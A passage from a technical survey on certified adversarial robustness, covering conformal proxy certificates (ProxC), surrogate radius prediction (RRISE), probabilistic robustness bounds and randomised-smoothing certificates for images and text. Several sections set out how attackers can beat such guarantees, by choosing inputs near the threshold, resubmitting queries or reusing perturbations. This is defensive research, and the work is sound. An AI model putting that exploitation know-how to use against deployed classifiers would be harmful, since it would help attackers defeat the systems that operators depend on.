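The proof compares this threshold with the one an analyst would choose if the future input were already known, which is the lowest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 inputs is at most α. If the inputs are exchangeable, the future one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at the analyst's threshold is at most α. The operator's threshold is never lower than the analyst's, because the operator sets it as if the future input had the worst possible loss. The expected loss at the operator's threshold is therefore also at most α. The proof requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution.

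### A cheap substitute for the certificate

Zargarbashi and colleagues apply this idea to certification in a method called ProxC, for "proxy certificate". It aims to limit approvals of inputs whose predictions an attacker has flipped. The proxy test adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the input if the predicted class's score exceeds λ. The main version is calibrated and used as follows.

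1. For each calibration image, take a majority vote over 50 noisy copies to find the label, then use 1,950 more to compute the smoothing certificate at radius r.
2. Draw one further noisy copy and record the network's score for that label.
3. Among the images that smoothing did not certify, count those with a score above λ. Choose the lowest λ that keeps this count within the permitted number.
4. In deployment, find the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, test one more copy against λ, and approve or abstain.

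Images that smoothing certifies don't count towards the limit, because no perturbation within r can flip them. Some uncertified images are robust too, so the count overstates the number of dangerous approvals. Calibration requires no class labels, because the mistake is a change in the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. However, the calibration images must be clean, and the network must not have trained on them, because training images are not exchangeable with future ones.

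### Correcting for perturbations

Calibrating on clean images is not enough, because an attacker can try to raise the proxy's score as well as flip the prediction. Smoothing limits this too. If the proxy approves noisy copies of x with probability p, it approves noisy copies of any input within distance r with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). ProxC therefore calibrates at a stricter level,

α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

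so that even the largest possible increase only brings the rate back up to α.

The smoothing bound applies to each image separately, whereas α_r limits an average over images. The bound can be applied to the average because it is a concave function of p, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the bounds for individual images is at most the bound evaluated at their average p. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), by the same three researchers, used this argument earlier for sets of labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability.

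This step can make the bound looser than necessary. Suppose σ = 0.5, r = 0.25, and the average approval probability is 1.6%. If every image has that same probability, an attacker might raise them all to 5%. But if the proxy always approves 1.6% of images and never approves the rest, an attacker cannot raise the average. ProxC's bound has to cover the first case even when the second holds.

The table works out the threshold for 500 calibration images, with α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5.

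| Radius r | Corrected level α_r | False approvals allowed among 500 | Fewest calibration images that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 24 | 19 |
| 0.12 | 0.030 | 13 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 7 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 0.0041 | 1 | 244 |
| 0.75 | 0.0008 | none possible | about 1,200 |

At radius 0.25, seven false approvals give (1 + 7)/501, or just under 0.016, and an eighth would exceed the limit, so the threshold is the eighth-highest score among the uncertified images. At radius 0.75, the 1 added in the numerator already gives 1/501, or about 0.002, which is above the limit of 0.0008. No threshold meets that limit, so the proxy rejects every input.

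### What ProxC guarantees

The final guarantee is

E[ max over x′ in B(x, r) of 1{f(x′) ≠ f(x)} · P(proxy approves x′) ] ≤ α.

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the perturbation flips the prediction. The probability P is over the proxy's noise, and the average E is over the calibration set and the future clean input x. The maximum is inside the average, so the guarantee covers an attacker who knows the network and the image and chooses the worst perturbation for each image separately, as long as the noise stays hidden. Smoothing has a failure probability of 0.1%, which raises ProxC's limit from 5% to at most 5.1%.

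Because the guarantee averages over calibration sets, the error rate for a particular set can exceed the guaranteed rate. Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images and measured how often the proxy accepted an image that smoothing had not certified. At radius 0 the rate averaged 5.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points, so roughly half of the sets probably exceeded 5%. An operator calibrates once and can't tell whether their set is one of these. With sets of 5,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.45 points.

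### Results and costs

The ImageNet results below use a tolerance of 5% and σ = 0.5. All figures are percentages of test images. The last column covers images that the proxy approved but smoothing did not certify.

| Network and radius | Smoothing, certified ratio | Smoothing, certified accuracy | ProxC, certified ratio | ProxC, certified accuracy | Approved without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
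| ResNet-50, 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, 0.25 | 64.9 | 53.6 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, 0.5 | 54.7 | 47.6 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, 0.75 | 45.5 | 41.1 | – | – | – |
| Vision transformer, 0.25 | 79.0 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 47.0 | 1.8 |
| Vision transformer, 0.5 | 68.4 | 51.6 | 37.5 | 34.0 | 0.3 |

With the ResNet-50, ProxC keeps 87% of smoothing's certified accuracy at radius 0.14 but only 59% at radius 0.5. Certification takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, but the label still takes 50, so the total per query falls from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of 39. Calibrating on 500 images takes about a million runs, which the savings offset after about 510 queries.

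Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that ProxC's certified accuracy of 48.5% at radius 0.14 is above the 41.2% of the largest LipNeXt, and that both need only a single run for certification. They also caution that the two guarantees differ in kind. LipNeXt needs less computation overall because it gets its label from that same run, while ProxC does not. On CIFAR-10, the smallest LipNeXt reached 71.2% at radius 0.14, while ProxC reached only 42.1% at the smaller radius of 0.12. LipNeXt's certificate also holds for every input. The noise level of 0.5 puts ProxC at a disadvantage because it is high for radii this small. Still, where a good Lipschitz network exists, an operator can get certificates with little computation and without accepting wrong approvals.

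ProxC can also act as a first filter, with the full smoothing certificate as a fallback for inputs that the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14 this certifies 72.35% of images, 2.29 points more than smoothing alone. Smoothing would have refused all of the additional images. Zargarbashi and colleagues put the average at 829 runs, assuming that the proxy rejects 39.9% of images. The certified ratio in the table implies a rejection rate of 43.9%, which would take about 907 runs. At radius 0.5 the proxy rejects three quarters of images, so the filter saves only about a quarter of the runs.

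One variant, ProxC-A, uses one noisy copy for both the label and the approval, so the whole procedure takes a single run. Its guarantee covers that randomised label, which can differ from one query to the next. The other variant, ProxC-H, needs more computation during calibration because it estimates each calibration image's approval probability from 20,000 noisy copies. It then applies the smoothing bound to each image before averaging, which avoids the loss from Jensen's inequality and allows calibration at nearly the full 5%. On the vision transformer at radius 0.5, ProxC-H raised the certified ratio from 37.5% to 49.8%. At radius 0.75, where the main version refuses every input, it certified 38.9%.

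For text, Zargarbashi and colleagues used a four-topic news classifier and an existing certificate based on randomly deleting word fragments. When the attacker could insert up to one fragment, ProxC certified 70.7% of articles, compared with 89.3% for the full certificate. With up to three insertions, the figures were 23.9% and 61.8%, and with up to five they were 4.5% and 14.6%.

These low approval rates expose a weakness in the guarantee, which limits wrong approvals as a share of all inputs rather than of approved inputs. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, the proxy approved 47.0% of clean images, and approved images without a certificate made up 2.8% of all images but 6% of approvals. In the text task with five insertions, the reported risk is 3.3% of all articles, but the proxy approves only 4.5%. If Zargarbashi and colleagues measured this risk as they did for images, almost three quarters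 of the approved articles had no certificate. An operator who relies on each approval should therefore consider the approval rate as well as α.

### Predicting the certified radius

ProxC returns a yes or no at a radius fixed in advance, whereas Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, returns a radius for each input. RRISE trains a surrogate, a second network that runs once on the clean image and predicts how often the base classifier would return each class under noise. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training changes only its final part. The training targets are class frequencies that Park and colleagues count in advance from noisy copies of every training image (10,000 per image in their main comparison).

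A surrogate can overestimate the top class's probability, which would make the radius too large. RRISE corrects for this with conformal calibration:

1. For each of M held-out images, record the surrogate's top probability, q.
2. Use noisy copies of the image to compute a lower bound on the true probability of that class.
3. Subtract the bound from q to get the amount by which the surrogate may have overestimated.
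4. Sort these amounts and take the one in position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, as the offset c.

The certified radius for a new image is σΦ⁻¹(q − c). With σ = 0.25, q = 0.95 and c = 0.05, it is 0.32, compared with 0.41 without the offset c. The radius is valid with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β covers the sampling error in step 2 and γ covers overestimates larger than the offset. If q − c exceeds one half, the surrogate's class also matches the smoothed classifier's, with the same probability. The operator can check this condition without drawing any noise.

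On four small-image datasets, the share of images that RRISE both classified correctly and certified at some positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of smoothing's. On CIFAR-10, the shares were 70.3% for RRISE and 70.9% for smoothing. But Park and colleagues set β + γ to 0.25 in this comparison, so up to a quarter of future images could receive a radius that is too large. They also set smoothing's failure probability to 25%, instead of the usual 0.1%. The comparison is therefore fair, but it is little evidence of how RRISE performs at the error rates that most users of certificates expect.

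RRISE saves computation overall only after enough queries. Preparing the targets takes 10,000 runs for each training image, and each later query saves about 10,000 runs, so RRISE breaks even after roughly as many queries as there are training images. Park and colleagues report a break-even point of about 50,000 queries for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They did not test ImageNet, where the same calculation gives about 1.3 million. Compared with smoothing methods that stop sampling early, RRISE breaks even on CIFAR-10 after around 200,000 queries.

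RRISE has no counterpart to ProxC's correction for perturbations. Its calibration result applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the calibration images, which excludes attacked images. Since the surrogate is an ordinary network, an attacker can search for a small change that makes it assign a high probability to the wrong class. The certified radius also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the surrogate. If RRISE certifies a clean image as "cat" at radius 0.3, the smoothed classifier returns "cat" everywhere within 0.3, but the surrogate, whose answer the system uses, might not. RRISE is therefore better suited to estimating how robust a smoothed classifier is on ordinary inputs than to checking inputs that may have been attacked.

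### Linking confidence to robustness

A network's own confidence can also serve as a cheap indicator of robustness. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, or PAG robustness, certify statements of the following form: among inputs that the network classifies with confidence κ or higher, all but a small fraction are at least a distance ρ from the nearest input with a different prediction. In symbols,

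P(rob(X) < ρ | conf(X) ≥ κ) < ε / p_min,

where rob(X) is the distance that a chosen robustness test reports for a random input X, and p_min is a lower limit on the share of inputs with confidence κ or higher.

In the proof, each input is a point on a chart with confidence on one axis and robustness on the other. Inputs that violate the statement for a given ρ and κ lie in one corner, where confidence is high and robustness is low. With high probability, a large enough random sample is an ε-net, meaning it contains at least one point from every such corner whose probability is ε or more. So if the sample has no point in a corner, that corner's probability is below ε. Dividing this bound by p_min gives a bound for confident inputs only.

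For ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and 99% confidence, the sample needs 989,534 inputs and the failure rate among confident inputs is below 1%. For a single pair of ρ and κ fixed in advance, about 53,000 inputs without a violation would be enough. The larger sample covers all pairs at once, so an operator can look up the distance for a new input's confidence. The sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, because the proof uses only two numbers per input.

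The strength of the result depends on the robustness test. For their networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Blohm and colleagues used a verifier, which gives true lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On CIFAR-10 they used the PGD attack, so the guarantee is only that PGD will rarely find a nearby adversarial example for a confident input.

The guarantee also requires independent samples from the real input distribution. Blohm and colleagues did not have a million real images, so they added Gaussian noise to validation images. They prove that if the sampling distribution differs from the real one by a total variation distance Λ (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the values above, Λ = 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.005 raises it above 100%. The results in practice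 were better than this suggests, with 211 of 230 trials consistent with the guarantee on unseen test images. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of the other 19 to particular data splits.

### Distances inside the network

ProxC, RRISE and PAG robustness all require a distance between inputs. For text, no single distance suits every task. "I am happy" and "I am sad" have the same sentence structure but opposite sentiment, so whether the difference should matter depends on the task. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead measures distance between the vectors that two inputs produce in a hidden layer of the network.

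They define the volatility of a labelled input (x, y) at layer k as

E[ |loss(x, y) − loss(x′, y′)| / d_k(x, x′) ],

where d_k is the distance between the two inputs in layer k, and the average is over other labelled inputs (x′, y′) from the data distribution that receive a different output. Volatility is high if inputs that the network represents similarly have very different losses. A network is knowledge continuous at level v if its average volatility is below v. The ratio resembles a Lipschitz constant, but v limits only an average over data.

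The main theorem starts from a reference set A, which can be any part of the data with positive probability. It bounds the share of unusual inputs among those within a hidden distance t of A. An input is unusual if its loss differs from that of a random input by more than η on average. If distances in the layer have no upper limit, Sun and colleagues simplify the bound to

v · t / (η · (1 − P(A))).

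For example, if v is 0.1, t is 0.5, η is 1 and A contains half of the data, at most 10% of the inputs near A are unusual. The result applies to losses, not predictions. It applies to inputs drawn from the data distribution, so it doesn't cover a particular sentence an attacker has written. Sun and colleagues explain that they need the average because many points in a language model's hidden layers don't correspond to any text.

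However, the simplified bound fails for rare reference sets. Suppose 0.1% of inputs form a tight cluster with a loss of 10, and all other inputs have a loss of 0 and lie at a hidden distance of 1 from the cluster. The average volatility is just under 0.02. If A is the cluster, t is 0.5 and η is 5, the formula gives a limit of 0.2%. But the only inputs within 0.5 of the cluster are its own members, all of which are unusual, so the true share is 100%. The proof divides by a lower bound on the share of data near A, and that share is tiny when A is rare.

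The evidence for volatility as a practical measure is better. Across a range of language models, average volatility explained 35% of the variation in how often a word-substitution attack succeeded. Penalizing volatility during training raised the accuracy of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, from 47.9% to 75.1% on film reviews altered by that attack. It did not lower BERT's accuracy on clean reviews.

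### Shifts, uneven risk and chosen inputs

Park et al. and Zargarbashi et al. both say that distribution shift limits their methods. If a new camera or a new topic in the news changes the clean inputs, for example, the calibration set no longer represents them. Zargarbashi et al. suggest recalibrating on a few recent unlabelled inputs, which is computationally feasible because only those inputs need the full certificate. But the recent inputs must be clean, and an operator who suspects an attack can't be sure that they are.

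An operator could also allow for a shift in advance. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds how much the average loss can rise when the input distribution shifts by a limited Wasserstein distance, which measures how far inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, a shift of w raises the average loss by at most L · w. The paper also extends the analysis to losses without such a constant. The operator still has to guess how large the shift will be.

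*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian distribution to each class in the output of a pretrained network and computes a margin certificate from the fitted distributions. The certificate holds for each input separately, rather than over a distribution of inputs, provided that the pretrained network's local Lipschitz bound is valid. A poor Gaussian fit lowers certified accuracy, by an amount the paper bounds, but does not make a certificate false.

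Even without a shift, the risk varies by class. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, four of the ten classes exceeded ProxC's corrected level of 2.97%, with trucks highest at 3.46%. Measured as a share of approvals, the risk ranged from 3.8% for ships to 12.4% for deer. On ImageNet at the same radius, it was zero in the best 100 classes and 4.28% in the worst 100. Zargarbashi and colleagues mention separate thresholds for each class as a remedy, but each class then needs its own calibration images. At radius 0.25 the minimum is 62 per class, or 62,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and certifying them would take 124 million runs of the network.

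ProxC assumes that the attacker does not control the distribution of clean inputs. This is reasonable if the attacker tampers with other people's images, but a spammer writes both the original message and the changes to it. Such an attacker can keep submitting the kind of input that the proxy gets wrong. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, images with proxy scores between 0.66 and 0.88, just above the threshold, had a risk of 10% to 11%, while the highest-scoring tenth of images had a risk of 0.1%. If an attacker submits only images from the first group, the proxy is wrong at least twice as often as the 5% tolerance allows.

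## Whether a small failure probability protects against an attacker

An attacker who picks which images to submit can push ProxC's error rate above 5%, because the 5% is an average over a distribution that the attacker doesn't have to follow. Likewise, any failure probability in a guarantee refers to a random draw, and it limits an attacker only if the attacker can't influence that draw. If the attacker chooses the outcome, a 1% failure rate gives no protection, because the attacker will choose a case in which the guarantee fails.

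### Who controls the draw

In randomised smoothing, the defender draws the noise at random, so even if an attacker knows everything about the network, the guarantee fails with probability α on each attempt.

Probabilistic robustness assumes that the perturbation is drawn at random, but an attacker chooses it. Mu and Lim illustrate the danger of adversarial examples with a slightly altered stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a speed limit sign. Yet the measure they recommend averages over random perturbations, so one such alteration hardly changes it.

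ProxC's guarantee involves the proxy's noise and the clean input. The defender controls the noise, and an attacker controls the clean input only in some deployments, such as spam filtering. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that when attackers could only perturb ordinary inputs, wrong approvals stayed within the tolerance, even under an attack designed to break smoothing.

### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

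A geometric example shows how far apart random and chosen perturbations can be. Place an input at the centre of a ball of radius 1 in d = 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and passes at distance 1/2 from the input. Let c be the nearest point on the boundary, measured from the input, and let u be the length of a perturbation δ along the direction of c. The perturbations that cause a failure are those with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 and u ≥ 1/2. For each of them:

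1. ‖δ − c‖² = ‖δ‖² − u + 1/4.
2. Since ‖δ‖² is at most 1 and u is at least 1/2, this is at most 0.75.
3. All failures therefore lie in a ball of radius √0.75 around c, whose volume is 0.75^(d/2) times that of the original ball.

For d = 3,072, this share is 0.75 to the power 1,536, which is below 10⁻¹⁹¹. A tester who draws perturbations uniformly from the ball would in practice never find a failure. An attacker needs only one step slightly longer than 1/2, straight towards the boundary, and the network's gradient gives the direction.

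In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that the chance of random noise pushing an input across a flat boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call a classifier probabilistically stable if random noise almost never makes it fail, and point out that an attacker may still find its failures easily.

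A random test establishes very little about the worst case. In this example, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% proves only that a flat boundary is at least 0.056 from the input, which is less than 6% of the ball's radius.

Real networks show the same pattern less sharply. Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient attack typically succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the size of the smallest successful attack. At least one perturbation succeeded on 0.17% of these images when the radius was twice that size, 2.6% when it was five times, and 41% when it was ten times. If the boundaries were flat, the last figure would be about 0.003%, so the geometric example exaggerates how safe random noise is. On full-size ImageNet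 photographs, where d is 150,528, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of images for a ResNet-50, while random noise from a ball with a radius ten times the attack's size affected only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in twelve ordinary classifiers on three image datasets. Under uniform noise of up to 16/255 per value, between 83% and 97% of correct predictions stayed correct on average. Under a standard suite of attacks with the same limit, no more than 0.02% did for any classifier. In Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, adding noise during training greatly reduced accuracy and left the networks almost as vulnerable to attack.

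The dimensions that matter can be far fewer than the input values. Zhou and colleagues found that the features their language models used for each task varied mainly along four or five directions, and they give this as the reason random changes to prompts did so much damage. In five dimensions, about 10% of the ball lies beyond a flat boundary at half the radius, so a tester would find failures almost at once.

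### An attacker who concentrates on one point

The density-ratio bound, P(A) ≤ K · Q(A) + ε, protects against a wrong guess about the distribution of perturbations. In the 3,072-dimensional example, the reference failure rate Q(A) is below 10⁻¹⁹¹. Even if the real distribution were 10¹⁰⁰ times as dense in places as the reference, the real failure rate inside the ball would stay below 10⁻⁹¹, so natural variation would be extremely unlikely to cause a failure.

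The bound gives no guarantee against an attacker who always submits the same harmful perturbation. If A contains only that perturbation, Q(A) is 0, because a single point has no volume, but P(A) is 1. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ K · 0 + ε, so ε has to be 1, and the bound allows a failure rate of up to 100%.

Adding a little randomness to the attack makes no practical difference. If an attacker spreads perturbations evenly over the failing region, K is finite but equals 1/Q(A), which is above 10¹⁹¹, so K · Q(A) is again 1.

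### Why smoothing can use random noise

Sutton and colleagues argue that methods that use random noise to detect or defend against adversarial examples may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension. This is true of searching for failures inside the ball, but smoothing uses its samples differently.

With σ = 0.5, Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 28, so noisy copies land far outside the ball of radius 1. Along any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the flat boundary is one standard deviation away and 15.9% of noisy copies cross it. The predicted class therefore has probability pA = 0.841, and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) is 0.5, which equals the distance to the boundary. With 100,000 samples, the procedure would typically certify a radius of about 0.49.

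Smoothing calculates how close a harmful perturbation could be, without having to find one, by measuring how often the class changes under much larger noise.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can't influence a classifier's random noise may still be able to get a new draw by resubmitting the input. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) studies an attacker who submits the same input until the classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier uses fresh noise and is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.99 and 100 attempts, that is 37%. The attacker needs to see only the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, Lucas and colleagues found that smoothed classifiers became less accurate as the number of attempts rose, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies of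 the input.

The same arithmetic applies to false certificates. Suppose that an input doesn't qualify for a certificate, but the procedure wrongly issues one with probability 0.001. Over 1,000 attempts with fresh noise, the chance of at least one false certificate is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The failure probability is an upper limit, which an attacker reaches only with an input that barely fails to qualify. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires pA to be at least 84.1%. If the true pA is 83.6%, which corresponds to a radius of 0.49, the chance that 100,000 samples falsely certify a radius of 0.5 is below one in a trillion per attempt.

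Getting the system to certify a wrong class is even harder. If a wrong class has a probability of 40% at the clean image, the smoothing bound limits it to 77% anywhere within distance 0.5, below the 84.1% required for certification. Repeated attempts can therefore help the attacker only if the smoothed classifier was already close to a tie on the clean image.

A system that skips certification and uses only Cohen and colleagues' faster majority vote is more vulnerable to an attacker. The attacker can sometimes force a near tie, where the vote returns the wrong class about once in 2,000 queries. Over 1,000 such queries, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 39%.

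ProxC's tolerance is much larger, so repetition can matter more. If the proxy approves a flipped image on 5% of noise draws, submitting it 14 times gives the attacker a better than even chance of at least one approval. But the guarantee also allows the proxy to always approve a few flipped images and never approve the others, in which case resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker.

### What limits on queries would change

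A limit of ten attempts per input would reduce the probability from 63% to 1%. The operator would have to count attempts across accounts, because a group of attackers can divide the attempts among themselves. The operator would also have to recognise slightly altered copies of the same image.

For smoothing, a simpler remedy is to lower α. Setting it to one in a million keeps the chance of a false certificate below 0.1% over 1,000 attempts and shrinks the certified radius only slightly. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on α. ProxC has no equally easy remedy. At radius 0.25, reducing its tolerance from 5% to 0.05% would raise the smallest usable calibration set from 62 images to about 13,000.

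Lucas and colleagues recommend removing the randomness by using the same noise for every query. Against a gradient attack, smoothing with fixed noise was as robust as smoothing with fresh noise once each vote used about five noisy copies of the input. For another defence, which cleans images with a diffusion model, fixed noise reduced accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, and the defence had to alternate between three noise patterns to recover the difference. Fixed noise also weakens the proof behind a smoothing certificate. An attacker can change one pixel and try again, and anyone who learns the noise can search for an input on which it gives the wrong result.

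A probabilistic robustness guarantee does not protect against an attacker who has a copy of the network, however strictly the system limits queries, because the attacker can compute a harmful perturbation in private and submit it once. A query limit helps only against attackers who have to use the system's outputs to find the perturbation.

### When a statistical guarantee is the relevant one

Supporters of probabilistic robustness don't claim that it stops a capable attacker. Robey and colleagues place it in a tradition from control theory and operations research, where designers require a system to withstand all but a small share of disturbances. Disturbances such as wind and measurement error aren't chosen to exploit a controller's weak point. If an operator faces only variation of this kind, worst-case robustness measures the wrong risk. Sutton and colleagues' ResNet-50 would look almost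 useless by a worst-case measure, although random noise much larger than the attacks rarely changed its predictions.

The same argument applies to the unsophisticated attackers whom Wang and colleagues mention. In the geometric example, an attacker who only tries random noise is as harmless as a noisy sensor. But relying on this is risky, because attackers can improve. Sutton and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier, a perturbation that works on one input is very likely to work on others of the same class. An attacker who obtains one successful perturbation could then reuse it without access to the network.

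A statistical guarantee can also be enough when an approved input still has to pass a stronger check. ProxC's fallback mode instead runs the full certificate only on inputs that the proxy rejects, so nothing catches a wrong approval. An operator who expects attacks could reverse this and run the full certificate only on inputs that the proxy approves. A mistake by the proxy would then waste computation or cause an unnecessary refusal, but it couldn't produce a false certificate.

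The reversed order certifies fewer images than smoothing alone. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues' figures imply that it would certify 53.8% of clean images with about 1,145 runs of the network per image. Smoothing alone certifies 70.1% with 2,000 runs.

The table matches deployments with guarantees.

| Deployment | Suitable guarantee | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers write the whole input, as with spam | Margin or smoothing certificate for each received input | Neither corrects an error on the unaltered input |
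| Attackers can retry without limit | Margin certificate, or smoothing with a very small α | Smoothing needs fresh noise that the attacker can't predict |
| Attackers alter some of many ordinary inputs, and the operator can tolerate a few wrong approvals, as in a dataset audit | Calibrated guarantee with a correction for perturbations, such as ProxC | Clean inputs must resemble the calibration set, and attackers must have few retries |
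| Inputs vary through sensor noise or typing errors, with no attacker | Probabilistic robustness | The reference distribution must be close enough to the real one |
| A quick check precedes a stronger one | Calibrated guarantee | Under attack, the stronger check must run on approved inputs |

Some deployments need more than one row, such as a road camera that faces sensor noise every day and may occasionally face an altered sign. A worst-case certificate at radius r covers both as long as the change stays within r, because no perturbation of that size, random or deliberate, can change the prediction. But when an image can't be certified, that result gives no information about how the classifier behaves under ordinary noise, as Mu and Lim note of deterministic certificates in general. For those images, the operator can still use an estimate of probabilistic robustness to learn how often noise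 alone will cause a mistake.

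## Whether guarantees carry over to text

Certificates for images assume that a small enough change can't alter what a picture shows. This assumption fails for text, because the smallest possible change is to replace, insert or delete one word or character, and that can be enough to reverse the meaning. For example, inserting "not" into "I would recommend this film" turns a positive review into a negative one. Because text can't change by less than one edit, the distance between texts is measured by the number of edits, and certified radii are whole numbers.

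Smoothing requires only that noisy copies of the original input overlap with noisy copies of the altered input. Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, but a defender can create this overlap by randomly hiding, replacing or deleting them. Most certificates count tokens, which are the words or fragments of words that language models read, and "word" here covers both.

### What the attacker may change

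Researchers mostly use four perturbation sets for text.

| Perturbation set | What the attacker may do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Replace words with entries from a fixed list of synonyms | Words not on the list, typing errors, insertions, deletions |
| Word replacement | Replace up to k words with any other words | Insertions and deletions |
| Edit distance | Make up to k insertions, deletions or replacements | Paraphrases that take more than k edits |
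| Appended text | Add up to k words at the end | Any change to the original words |

The choice between word replacement and edit distance matters because the two can measure the same change very differently. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 100-word article and adds one at the end, almost every position holds a different word, so the change counts as about 100 replacements but only two edits. Of the four sets, only the synonym lists treat "not" differently from "the".

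### Hiding words at random

The simplest certification method for text hides each word independently with probability β and runs the base classifier on what remains. As before, pA is the probability that the classifier returns class A for a randomly masked copy of the original text. The proof for an attacker who changes k words is as follows.

1. Hide the same randomly chosen positions in the original and the altered text.
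2. With probability β^k, all k changed words are hidden. The two masked texts are then identical, so the classifier gives the same answer for both.
3. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − β^k, the classifier may see a changed word. At worst, it returned A for all of these copies of the original and returns A for none of the altered ones.

The probability of A for the altered text is therefore at least

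pA − (1 − β^k).

A needs a probability above one half to win a majority vote. With β = 0.9, two changes can lower the probability by 0.19, so pA has to be above 0.69. Six changes require a pA above 0.97. Seven can't be certified, because even a pA of 1 could fall to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, solve the same inequality for the radius. If A needs a probability of at least τ, the certified radius is

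log(1 − pA + τ) / log β, rounded down.

With pA = 0.95, τ = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the guarantee covers up to 5 word changes. At β = 0.5 it covers none, so under a majority vote the defender has to hide more than half of the words to certify even one change. When 90% of the words are hidden, a classifier may still recognise the topic of a 200-word article from the 20 that remain, but it has much less chance with a 20-word sentence, where only two remain.

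### The worst case as a knapsack problem

In the proof for Gaussian noise, the worst-case classifier returns A wherever the likelihood ratio is below a threshold. This ratio varies continuously, so some threshold always gives A a probability of exactly pA around the original input. With discrete noise, the ratio takes only discrete values, and many noisy texts share each one. For a masked copy of the original text, the ratio is 0 if a changed word is visible, because the altered text could never produce that copy, and 1 if all the changed words are hidden. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that every threshold may then give A a probability either below or above pA, so the worst-case classifier has to return A on only a fraction of the texts that share one ratio.

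Lee, Yuan and colleagues gave the general solution in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They sort the groups by likelihood ratio, then assign A to whole groups in order and to only part of the last one, so that the total equals pA. Chen and colleagues describe this as a fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag with items that can be cut into pieces. Each possible noisy text is an item whose weight is its probability around the original input and whose value is its probability around the altered one. The bag must hold a weight of exactly pA with as little value as possible.

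In a small example with a vocabulary of five words, the noise keeps each word with probability 0.6 and replaces it with each of the other four with probability 0.1. The attacker changes one word, and pA is 0.95. The unchanged words have the same probabilities under the original and altered texts, so they cancel out and only the changed position matters.

| Word after noise | Probability around original | Probability around altered text | Ratio | Part assigned to A | Probability of A after the attack |
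|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original word | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | all | 0.1 |
| One of the three other words | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | all | 0.3 |
| The attacker's word | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | half | 0.3 |

The first two groups have a total probability of 0.9, so reaching 0.95 takes half of the third. After the attack, A has a probability of at least 0.7, so the prediction is certified against one changed word. With two changed words there are five groups, with ratios from 1/36 to 36, and the same calculation guarantees A a probability of only 0.40. The certified radius is therefore 1.

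Masking with the same β of 0.4 guarantees only 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 after one change. Random replacement gives a higher guarantee here because it sometimes turns the original word into the attacker's word, which creates more overlap. This almost never happens in a real vocabulary, and with 50,257 words the guarantee for random replacement also falls to 0.35. Chen and colleagues prove that at equal pA and β, random replacement never certifies a smaller radius than masking unless β is almost 1, and that the two guarantees converge as the vocabulary grows.

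If only pA is known about the classifier, no method can guarantee more than the fractional solution. A classifier that gives yes-or-no answers can't return A on part of a text, so treating the items as indivisible could give a slightly better bound. But the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and Chen and colleagues used the fractional version for all their results.

### Deletion and edit distance

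The early smoothing methods for text covered only word replacements, not insertions or deletions. SAFER (2020) handled synonyms, and RanMASK (2021) used masking to handle arbitrary replacement words. RS-Del (2023) covered insertions and deletions by deleting parts of the input at random, which worked well for detecting malware. CERT-ED (2024) applied the same idea to natural language.

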